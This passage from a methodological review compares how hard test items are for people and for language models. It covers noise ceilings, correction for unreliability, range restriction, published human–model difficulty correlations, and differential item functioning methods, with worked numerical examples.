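The best result on Eedi was 0.58, well above chance but well below the human control. Llama 3 8B scored higher than GPT-4 on all three datasets and higher than Llama 3 70B on two, but the 70B model did clearly better on WordBank. Adding invented details to the personas, such as working memory and anxiety about mathematics, did not help.

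He-Yueya and colleagues also trained three small models on records of real people's answers, excluding the items and people in the test set. Training beat the best prompt only on WordBank, where the best trained model matched the children's item difficulties about as well as data from 10 to 20 real children would.

These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the correlations shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. The finding about size has partly held up. Li and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably match human difficulty better, and *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that models weaker at mathematics often simulated struggling students better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, reached a rank correlation of 0.89 on Zhou and colleagues' fraction items with skill profiles in the same proportions as the students'.

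### Noise ceilings

Item difficulties estimated from two random samples of Eedi pupils correlated at 0.93 rather than 1 because each sample gives slightly inaccurate estimates. The correlation between two sets of estimates that differ only because of sampling is called a noise ceiling. Readers need it to judge whether a correlation of 0.85 is good or bad.

In *ROAR-CAT*, a study of an online reading test, participants decided whether each of 252 strings of letters was a real word. The researchers estimated difficulties separately for a laboratory sample of 306 people and three groups of school students, then correlated each school group's difficulties with the laboratory sample's. To find the ceilings for these correlations, they pooled everyone, assigned people at random to groups of about the original sizes, and repeated the analysis 50 times.

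| School group | Students | Observed correlation | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools for students with language-based learning disabilities | 109 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Public schools, fewer low-income students | 315 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Public schools, mostly low-income students | 1,230 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The students with learning disabilities had the lowest correlation with the laboratory sample, 0.82. Their group was small, which limited how high a correlation could be expected, and theirs was only 0.06 below that limit. The largest group had a higher correlation, but it was 0.11 below the highest value expected for that group.

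Some published ceilings don't measure how closely two separate samples of people would agree. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gets an upper bound close to 1.0 by comparing an IRT equation's predictions for an average person with the observed share of people who answered correctly, which checks how well the equation describes people.

### Correcting for unreliability

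A noise ceiling can also be used to estimate what the correlation would be without sampling error. Treat each estimated difficulty as a true value plus an error. The reliability of a set of difficulties is the share of its variance that comes from the true values:

reliability = variance of true difficulties / variance of estimated difficulties

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they widen the spread of both sets of difficulties without making them vary together any more or less. The observed correlation is then expected to be the true correlation multiplied by √(r_human × r_model), where r_human and r_model are the two reliabilities. Dividing by this factor reverses the effect:

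corrected r = r / √(r_human × r_model)

Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. For Eedi, the human control compares two samples of the same size from the same population, so its result of 0.93 can be used as the human-side reliability. Assuming a model-side reliability of 0.90, the divisor would be √(0.93 × 0.90), or about 0.915, and the best result would rise from 0.58 to about 0.63.

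Noise in the estimates would then explain little of the disagreement between models and pupils. If the model reliability were only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be about 0.72, and it would reach 1 only if the reliability fell to 0.36.

On Duolingo the human control was only 0.74, even with 500 people in each sample. Learners got more than 87% of the answers right, so there were few errors to estimate difficulty from. Correcting for unreliability, with the same assumed model reliability of 0.90, raises the best result from 0.43 to about 0.53. The gap between Eedi and Duolingo shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10, so about a third of the original gap may have come from noisier human data.

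The human control is a useful benchmark, but a model's correlation can exceed it because both sets of human estimates contain sampling error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows that the square of a perfect predictor's correlation with human ratings estimates the correlation between two rounds of ratings. By the same reasoning, a model that matched the pupils' true difficulties exactly would correlate at about √0.93, or 0.96, with the estimates from one sample.

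A researcher can estimate reliability on the model side by splitting the test takers into two halves, fitting each half separately and correlating the two sets of difficulties. Each fit uses only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts the correlation r upward. A correlation of 0.82 between halves gives a reliability of 0.90 for the full group.

How the runs are split into halves should depend on the claim. If the claim is about models in general, all runs of one model should go in the same half, and so should related models. If the claim is only about particular models, it is reasonable to split their runs between the halves.

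The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological experiments with realistic noise. In one example, noise reduced a correlation of 0.78 to 0.33. In another simulation, where the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

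Reliabilities are also estimates, so their uncertainty should widen the margin of error. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) includes an example with an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5, each estimated from 100 people. The standard 95% interval, which treats the reliabilities as exact, runs from 0.95 to 1. Allowing for their uncertainty lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.84.

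Errors can also be related across the two groups. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that some kinds of error raise a correlation instead of lowering it, and that Spearman's formula is right only for simple, unrelated errors. Errors could be related if researchers tune a simulation with answers from the same people whose difficulties it is meant to match, since chance features of that sample would then affect both sets of difficulties.

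For these reasons, studies should report the raw correlation and the ceiling first, with the corrected value as a supplement. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), for example, shows uncorrected correlations between models and people next to the correlation between two halves of the human data.

### How a test can lower the correlation by itself

A narrow range of difficulty lowers the correlation even when people and models agree completely. Suppose every item has the same true difficulty for both groups, and the errors in each set of estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the expected correlation is 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the expected correlation is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09), or 0.64.

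The range of item difficulties also affects how large a real disagreement looks. Suppose there is no sampling error, but each item's difficulty for models differs from its difficulty for people by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.89 on the wide test and 0.62 on the narrow one, although the disagreements are equally large. Comparing correlations from tests with different ranges can therefore be misleading.

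Psychologists call this restriction of range. It is common in hiring, where employers have data only on the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that every standard correction requires the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations. For test items, researchers would need to know how widely difficulty varies in some larger population of items, which they seldom define.

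Ceiling effects are one cause of a narrow range. If the researcher drops the items that every model solves, only the harder part of the test remains. The alternative is to give those items an arbitrary difficulty. *Evaluating professionalism in medical undergraduates using selected response questions* assigned a difficulty of −5 to each of 21 exam items that every student answered correctly.

An arbitrary value can badly distort a Pearson correlation. For example, 20 items might have difficulties that are unrelated between people and models, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Adding two items that everyone in both groups solves, with their difficulties set to −5, raises Pearson's correlation from 0 to 0.69 but Spearman's only to about 0.25.

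Guessing compresses the hard end of the scale. Without guessing, someone of ability 0 would solve an item of difficulty 2 about 12% of the time and an item of difficulty 4 about 2% of the time. With a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, these rates become 34% and 26%. A Rasch model doesn't account for guessing, so it would estimate the difficulties at about 0.7 and 1.0. The gap shrinks from 2 units to less than 0.4, and sampling error can easily reverse the order.

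*Controlling Bias in Both Constructed Response and Multiple-Choice Items* confirms that the size of this bias depends on the item's difficulty. If only one group guesses, the relation between the two groups' item difficulties also becomes curved, which lowers Pearson's correlation further. Researchers can reduce the bias by adding a guessing floor to the equation. *ROAR-CAT* set this floor at 0.5 because each question had two possible answers.

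### What to check in a reported correlation

The number of items deserves as much attention as the number of test takers. With 50 items, a correlation of 0.58 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.74. He-Yueya and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.04 for their best Eedi result, but they used the same 50 questions throughout, so this excludes uncertainty from the choice of questions. A study that ranks models by alignment should resample the items and show that the differences between models persist.

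When items come from several tests or subjects, the correlation between human and model difficulties can be high just because both groups find the same tests or subjects harder. Suppose that within each of two tests, human and model difficulties are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the average difficulty for both groups is −2 on one test and 2 on the other, pooling equal numbers of items from each test gives a correlation of 0.8. Calculating the correlation separately for each test would reveal that the difficulties are unrelated within tests.

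A scatter plot of the two sets of difficulties shows many of the other problems, including curves, clusters and a few extreme items that produce most of the correlation. Researchers should mark on it the items that everyone solved or everyone failed, and state how they handled those items. If Pearson's and Spearman's correlations differ widely, the plot will often show why.

Finally, the study should report a noise ceiling for samples of its size, the reliability of the models' difficulty estimates, and the number of distinct models that produced the responses. A low correlation is good evidence that people and models find different items hard if the ceiling is high, the difficulty estimates are reliable for both, and the study used a wide range of items. If the models' estimates are unreliable, a low correlation may only mean that the study had too few models or too few failures to establish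 an ordering.

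## How far human and model orderings agree in published studies

Published correlations between human and model difficulty range from below zero to about 0.9. Much of this spread arises because studies measure human difficulty differently. Some use people's actual errors, and others use substitutes such as school grade, expert ratings or answer length. Some studies instead ask models to predict what people will find hard, which a model could do well even if its own mistakes were very different from people's.

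### Difficulty estimated from people's answers

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank gave 1,053 four-option questions to 18 freely downloadable models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US school testing program, supplied 549 of the questions, which covered reading, history and economics. The other 504 were Cambridge reading questions for learners of English.

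They recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct letter, averaged over four arrangements of the options, rather than scoring the answers right or wrong. They then correlated this probability with the share of people who had answered each question correctly. If a model resembles a group of people, it should give the correct answer a higher probability on questions that more people get right.

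Agreement was highest on B1, the lowest Cambridge level, where Pearson's correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. The top of that range is close to the 0.58 that He-Yueya and colleagues obtained on school mathematics with role-playing prompts. On NAEP, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and they varied widely between grades. A second analysis compared each model with a pupil of average ability. Some of its correlations on fourth-grade history were negative, meaning that the models put more probability on the right answer when the question was harder for pupils. History and economics questions more often included images, which the models received only as text descriptions, so subject may not fully explain the differences in agreement.

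Larger models put nearly all their probability on one option, while people's answers are spread across several. Säuberli and colleagues tried to correct for this with temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. They chose the factor that brought the probabilities closest to the human answers and evaluated the models on those same answers, so the results are a best case.

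Scaling brought the larger models closer to the spread of human answers. But only a few very large models clearly beat a baseline that gave the correct option the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong options, and they did so only on B1 questions. The models' probabilities evidently carried little information about which wrong options tempt people. Smaller models made more mistakes, but this did not make them more human-like. After scaling, models of every size resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

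Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, ranked items by Rasch difficulties estimated from the right and wrong answers of 21 models, then compared this order with difficulties for students. Spearman's correlation was 0.13 on the medical licensing exam, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, 0.31 on the Cambridge questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. The SAT items have only three difficulty labels (easy, medium and hard), but this explains little of the low SAT correlations, because perfect agreement would still give 0.94 if each label had the same number of items.

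Ties matter more on the medical exam because it has so many saturated items. If the models tied on all of them, the correlation could not exceed about 0.75 even if humans and models ordered the other items identically, but that limit is still far above 0.13.

How hard students find an item is some guide to whether models fail it in mathematics, but almost no guide in medicine. Items that more than 90% of the models solved made up 76% of the whole medical exam and 70% of the third that students found hardest. On SAT mathematics, the share fell from 55% of all items to 32% of the hardest third.

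The mismatch was also almost entirely one-sided, with models solving many items that students found hard but rarely failing ones that students found easy. Among the third of items that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was at most 1.3% on each of the four exams.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) had earlier assembled a larger collection of difficulty labels from people's results, *Easy2Hard-Bench*. For nearly 4,000 mathematics competition problems, they started from the percentage of contestants who solved each one. For about 7,700 programming problems and 77,000 chess puzzles, they treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem and applied Glicko-2, a rating system developed from the one used for chess players. A problem's rating rises when a player fails to solve it, and rises more if the player is strong.

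In tests of six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, accuracy generally fell as difficulty for people rose, although Claude 3 Opus's accuracy rose with difficulty on the harder chess puzzles. The contest problems ranged from those written for middle-school pupils to those from a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and a downward trend is easier to detect over such a wide range. Average accuracy can also fall steadily even if human and model difficulty are only weakly correlated across individual problems.

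### Ratings, grade levels and length

Most AI benchmarks have no record of how people answered, so researchers often use labels or features of the text as proxies for human difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how well these proxies match difficulty for models. They estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of model scores, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They compared the resulting order with question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps and school grade, where the data allowed. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they also had expert ratings of difficulty and of the kind of thinking required.

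Most of the rank correlations were weak, below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on the competition problems in MATH, and 0.49, for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither pattern held on other datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The 0.56 is uncertain because a caption in the paper's appendix describes answer length as negatively correlated throughout.

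One ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It has a third-grade label, but it is in the hardest tenth of questions for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Kordi and colleagues give it as an example of a question that is easy for people and hard for models. But the grade label doesn't show how many third graders answer correctly, and plenty may get it wrong.

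A weak correlation between model difficulty and a proxy for human difficulty, such as grade level, doesn't show that model difficulty correlates weakly with people's actual error rates. If grade level had a correlation of 0.4 with people's error rates, and model difficulty matched those error rates perfectly, grade level would still have a correlation of only 0.4 with model difficulty. If grade level's correlation with model difficulty were 0.3 instead, the correlation between people's error rates and model difficulty could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99. Only data on people's answers could narrow that range.

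In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated Rasch difficulties from 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the problems' rated difficulty, as did the models' error rates. The ratings follow a scale for competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education community. However, researchers also use language models to apply this scale, so some or all of the "human" ratings may come from a model.

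Human and model orderings agreed more closely when people compared questions directly. Ding and colleagues estimated IRT difficulties from leaderboard models for GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. They then showed 50 participants pairs of questions and asked which was harder, taking the majority of five votes on each of 100 pairs per dataset. The models' order agreed with the majority on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the WinoGrande pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

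Many participants said they could not easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande pairs, but none said this about GSM8K. The number of steps in a word problem is probably easier to see than whatever makes a science question hard. These votes are impressions of difficulty, and people can be wrong about which of two questions they would fail.

Kordi and colleagues also tested whether their model-based order matters for training. They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty for models, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains were usually largest in neighboring groups and shrank with distance, and in distant groups the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worse on easy ones. But Qwen models trained on GSM8K improved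 over more of the range, and training on ARC changed little at any level.

This experiment shows that the difficulty of questions for models affects what models learn from them. Kordi and colleagues did not train on a human difficulty ordering, so the experiment doesn't show that one would work less well. Ding and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition problems they had ranked by contestants' results, and they also found the largest benefit when the training and test problems were similar in difficulty.

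### Predicting what people find hard

Li and colleagues tested whether models can predict which exam questions students will miss. They gave their 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 with student difficulty over the four exams. GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly but averaged only 0.34. The table compares these predictions with the difficulty order based on the models' own right and wrong answers.

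| Exam | Models' own answers | Predictions, average of 21 models | GPT-4.1's predictions | GPT-5's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models' own answers match student difficulty even less well than the models' predictions do. The table supports this for GPT-4.1, but for the average model the two sets of correlations are almost identical.

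The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the student data, and they clustered toward the easy end of the scale. Li and colleagues asked each model for four ratings, one without a role and one each as a weak, average and strong student. Averaging the four ratings raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise canceling out, since any single role was as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it.

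Models were also poor at predicting their own failures. When a question that a model answered wrongly was compared with one it answered correctly, the model had rated the missed question as harder 56% of the time, averaged across models. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-5 reached 67%. A model's difficulty ratings are therefore weak evidence of what is hard for that model, as well as an imperfect guide to what is hard for students.

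Results from Brazil's national high school exam, the ENEM, are similar. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ten models' ratings with official IRT difficulties for 1,031 questions. The researchers tried up to eight prompts per model, and with each model's best prompt the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic. On the other hand, the researchers replaced the diagrams and photographs in 38% of the questions with text descriptions, so the models may have missed part of what made those questions hard.

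All ten models rated the questions too easy on average, most by about one point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Brant and colleagues also show that a small average error doesn't necessarily mean the questions are ranked well. Giving every question the same average rating produced a smaller typical error than any of the models did, but it couldn't rank the questions.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalizes confusing easy with hard more than confusing easy with medium. GPT-4.1 did best among the large models, with 0.58 at zero temperature but only 0.45 at its default setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller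 language model that they trained on labeled questions from the same test, reached 0.63, but the test set had only 217 questions, so its lead over GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. All the large models struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 in particular tended to rate questions too easy.

Simulating students can work much better if the prompt says which skills each student lacks. In the fraction study by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on was first given no skill profiles, and the item difficulties it produced had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those for real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 with random profiles and 0.90 with profiles in the real students' proportions. The typical error in an item's difficulty fell from 6.3 units to 1.3 and 0.9, respectively.

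With 15 items, a correlation of 0.86 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.6 to 0.95. Some of the knowledge also came from earlier researchers, who had worked out which skills the test requires. The approach may extend beyond fractions. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Acquaye and colleagues that simulated pupils at NAEP's four official achievement levels, in the proportions found in the population. Its difficulty estimates for NAEP mathematics questions correlated with the real difficulties at 0.75 to 0.82.

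### Why the results differ

| Study | Human measure | Models | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Säuberli and colleagues | Share of people answering correctly | 18, answering | Pearson | 0.32 to 0.56 on the best group of items |
| Li and colleagues | Difficulty from student field tests | 21, answering | Spearman | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Ding and colleagues | Results of contestants and players | 6, answering | Accuracy by difficulty | Mostly falls as difficulty rises |
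| Kordi and colleagues | Grade, expert ratings, length, steps | 4,354 to 5,870 per dataset, answering | Spearman | Mostly below 0.3; highest 0.56 |
| *RIDE* | Rated competition level | 35, answering | Spearman | 0.34 |
| Ding and colleagues | Votes on the harder of two questions | Thousands, answering | Pairs in the same order | 73% to 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Difficulty from student field tests | 21, predicting | Spearman, average of four exams | 0.44 for GPT-4.1; 0.34 for GPT-5 |
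| Brant and colleagues | Official IRT difficulty | 10, predicting | Spearman | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | Easy, medium and hard labels | Several families, predicting | Weighted kappa | 0.58 for the best large model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Answers of 536 students | Gemini 3.0 Flash, simulating students | Spearman | 0.24 without skill profiles; 0.86 and 0.90 with them |

The choice of human measure can change the result even when the model data come from the same place. Kordi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used the Open LLM Leaderboard and studied ARC. Kordi and colleagues found only weak correlations with grade level and expert ratings, while Ding and colleagues found that the models' order matched people's votes on 74% of pairs. That would correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.66 if the pairs were a random sample and both sets of difficulties were roughly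 normally distributed. The estimate would be too high if the pairs had unusually large differences in difficulty, but the gap between the two studies' results is wide enough that the human measure probably accounts for much of it. Human working time could give a different result again.

The distinction between answering and simulating explains the highest figures. Correlations near 0.9 appear only where the prompt described what the simulated students knew.

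The number of models affects the results less than one might expect. When Kordi and colleagues refitted their difficulties with a random quarter of the models, the new order had a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the original. *RIDE* used fewer models but found agreement between human and model orderings similar to many of Kordi and colleagues' results. That agreement fell only from 0.34 to 0.28 when the researchers kept just the 11 Qwen models.

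The range of difficulty may matter more. Säuberli and colleagues calculated their correlations within a single school grade or language level, the leaderboard's version of MATH includes only the hardest of five levels, and *RIDE* drew on a collection of difficult problems. A test that ran from easy to very hard might show closer agreement.

None of this explains the differences between subjects. For the same 21 models, the same statistic was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Ties on the medical exam account for part of the gap. Another possible reason is that many medical questions depend on recalling facts. A rarely taught fact is hard for students, but it may appear many times in a model's training text. Säuberli and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their own results, that reading comprehension may work more alike in people and models than recall from long-term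 memory, which the history and economics questions require.

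## Finding the items that favour one group

A correlation between human and model item difficulties measures their overall disagreement, while tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can identify the items responsible. The analyst matches people with models of similar ability and compares their success on one item at a time. If the matched groups succeed at different rates, the item needs further review.

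### Matching people with models

Most analysts match on the total test score. They can also match on abilities estimated with IRT, which helps if people answered different sets of items.

It seems natural to leave the item being tested out of the total, because otherwise the item helps to choose its own matches. But if the data follow the Rasch equation, the full total contains everything the answers reveal about ability. People and models with the same total then have the same chance of success on any item without DIF. A total without the item lacks this property, and it can produce false DIF when one group is much abler than the other. The difference is small on a long test. In the US school testing program NAEP, as NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* explains, analysts match students on their score for the entire test booklet. (NCES is the National Center for Education Statistics, which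 runs NAEP.)

The comparison works only at scores found in both groups. If people score between 10 and 40 out of 50 and models score between 35 and 50, only scores from 35 to 40 contain both. The results then describe only the highest-scoring people and the lowest-scoring models, and might not hold outside that range.

With few models, most exact scores will have no model, so analysts combine neighboring scores into bands. *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, a guide to one item analysis program, recommends tenths or fifths of the score distribution when narrow bands would exclude too many test takers. But in a wide band, such as 30 to 40, the people may cluster near 30 and the models near 40, and the remaining gap in ability will look like DIF.

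### Mantel-Haenszel, worked by hand

The Mantel-Haenszel method needs only counts of right and wrong answers in each band. Suppose 200 people and 20 models answer an item, and the analyst uses two bands:

| Score band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

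α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

In band k, Aₖ people are right and Bₖ are wrong, Cₖ models are right and Dₖ are wrong, and Nₖ is the total number of test takers, which is 110 in each band here. The numerator is (60 × 8 + 90 × 4)/110, or 840/110, and the denominator is (40 × 2 + 10 × 6)/110, or 140/110, so the common odds ratio is 6.

The individual bands give the same result. In the low band, the odds of success are 60 to 40 for people, or 1.5, and 2 to 8 for models, or 0.25. In the high band, the odds are 9 for people and 1.5 for models. People's odds are six times the models' odds in both bands.

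With people as the reference group and models as the focal group, a ratio above 1 means that the item favors people. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to its delta scale, which reverses the direction:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

For a ratio of 6, Δ is about −4.2. A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group, here the models, than for people with matching scores.

NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008) defines three categories of effect size. An item belongs to category A, no DIF, if Δ does not differ significantly from 0 or its absolute value is below 1.0. It belongs to category C, strong DIF, if the absolute value is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other items belong to category B, weak DIF. Absolute values of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89, so a ratio of 6 is far above the threshold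 for strong DIF.

To test significance, the analyst calculates how many right answers people would have given if the item had no DIF. In the low band, people make up 100 of the 110 test takers, so they should account for 100/110 of the 62 right answers, or 56.4. The corresponding number in the high band is 87.3. People actually gave 150 right answers, compared with an expected 143.6. The test statistic is

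χ² = (|ΣAₖ − ΣE(Aₖ)| − 0.5)² / ΣVar(Aₖ)

where E(Aₖ) is the expected number. The variance in each band is the product of the numbers of people, models, right answers and wrong answers, divided by Nₖ²(Nₖ − 1). This gives 2.26 for the low band and 1.02 for the high band. The statistic is about 10.5, well above the usual cutoff of 3.84.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 2 to 18, mainly because there are only 20 models. If one more model in each band had answered correctly, the ratio would have been 3.6. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, so it would be too narrow if some rows were repeated runs of the same model.

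Mantel-Haenszel is easy to check and works with small samples, but it can miss non-uniform DIF. In the earlier example, people solve the item 12% of the time at low ability and 88% at high ability, while models solve it 38% and 62% of the time. With 100 people and 100 models in each band, these large differences cancel out and the odds ratio is exactly 1. They don't always cancel completely, and Mantel-Haenszel did flag the item with non-uniform DIF in the simulation in *Checking Equity*.

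### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can separate the two kinds of DIF. The analyst fits this equation to each item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG

P is the chance of a correct answer, X is the matching score, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The coefficient β₂ shifts the models' curve left or right, which represents uniform DIF. The interaction coefficient β₃ changes how steeply the models' success rises with the score, which represents non-uniform DIF. The analyst tests for either kind of DIF by checking whether adding both terms significantly improves the equation's fit.

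If X is 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, the equation fits the worked example exactly, with β₂ = −1.79 and β₃ = 0. The models' odds of success are e^−1.79, or one sixth, of people's, which is the earlier result with the ratio inverted. For the item whose curves cross, setting X to −1 and 1 gives β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −1.5, so the regression detects the DIF that Mantel-Haenszel missed.

The regression can also use exact scores instead of bands. But outside the range where the groups' scores overlap, it assumes that each group's curve keeps the same shape, which no data can confirm. Mantel-Haenszel avoids this assumption because a band with only one group adds nothing to either sum. An analyst using regression should therefore first limit the data to the shared range. The basic equation also has no floor for guessing, though *Checking Equity* describes a version that adds one.

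### Comparing IRT parameters

The most direct approach is to estimate each item's difficulty for people and for models, put both on one scale and test the difference. Lord's test, in its simplest form, is

z = (b_models − b_people) / √(SE_models² + SE_people²)

where SE is the standard error of each difficulty. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A fuller version tests difficulty and discrimination together.

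The likelihood-ratio test fits the equation to the data twice, once with the item's parameters equal in both groups and once with them free to differ. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how well the equation fits. The cutoff is 3.84 if only the difficulty can differ and 5.99 if the discrimination can too.

These methods estimate ability from the pattern of answers instead of the total score, and they can allow for guessing and unequal discrimination, but they need more data. In the physiology data from *Checking Equity*, both groups had fewer than the recommended 500 test takers. One hard item had such large standard errors that the researchers had to drop it before the three-parameter equation fitted well. For DIF analysis in general, NCES uses a guideline of 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller one.

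Few studies have 300 distinct models, and adding more people can't make up for having too few models. Suppose an item is 0.8 units harder for models, equivalent to 1.9 on the delta scale, and about half of each group solves it. With 1,000 people and 20 models, z is only about 1.8, and even a million people would leave it at 1.8. Keeping the 1,000 people but using 100 models raises z to 3.8.

The direction of each measure is easy to confuse:

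| Measure | Value when the item is harder for models |
|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, α | Above 1 |
| Delta, Δ | Below 0 |
| Regression coefficient, β₂, with no interaction | Below 0 |
| Difficulty for models minus difficulty for people | Above 0 |

### Testing many items

A 50-item test with no DIF will still produce two or three significant results on average at the 5% level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. Stricter cutoffs would remove some of the false flags but also miss more real DIF.

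*Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m. Suppose five items have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst flags the first three items. The fourth item would have been significant if tested alone, but its p-value is above its limit.

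The decision to flag an item should depend on both statistical significance and effect size, because a trivial difference can be significant in a huge sample and a large estimate can arise by chance in a small one. The ETS rules use both criteria. However, *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples, so an unflagged item may still have DIF.

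The flagged items also distort the matching. Suppose models fail five items on a 20-item test because they misread the diagrams. A model that scores 12 is probably more able than a person who scores 12, so the other 15 items will wrongly appear to favour models. Analysts often remove the flagged items from the matching score, match everyone again and retest every item. They repeat this until the set of flagged items stops changing.

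Zwick found that removing items flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) from the total score improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group, but can worsen it when the DIF is balanced. Balanced DIF largely cancels out in the total score, so removing items may only make the score shorter and noisier. Zwick advises removing the flagged items if the analyst doesn't know which pattern to expect.

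### The anchor problem

The items left in the matching score serve as anchors, and the analyst measures DIF on the other items relative to them. The choice of anchors can completely change which items appear to have DIF.

Suppose separate Rasch fits give four items difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 for people and −1, 0, 1 and −2 for models. The analyst can align the scales by giving both sets the same average. The human average is 0.5 and the model average is −0.5, so the analyst adds 1 to every model difficulty. The first three items then look harder for models by 1, and the fourth looks easier by 3. If the first three items are the anchors instead, they have no DIF and the fourth is easier for models by 4. If the fourth item is the anchor, the other three are all harder for models by 4.

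| Alignment | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 6 |
| Items 1 to 3 as anchors | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Item 4 as anchor | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 12 |

All three versions fit the data equally well, and more data cannot identify the right row. Moving from the second row to the first makes every item one unit harder for models, but it also makes every model one unit more able, so the chance of each correct answer stays the same. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that this also holds for the 2PL equation.

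In every row, the fourth item is four units easier for models relative to each of the other three. An analyst can report such relative differences without choosing an anchor, but cannot use the same answers to show that every item is harder for models. If the models were as able as the humans but all four items were one unit harder for the models, the results would be the same as if the items had no DIF and the models were one unit less able.

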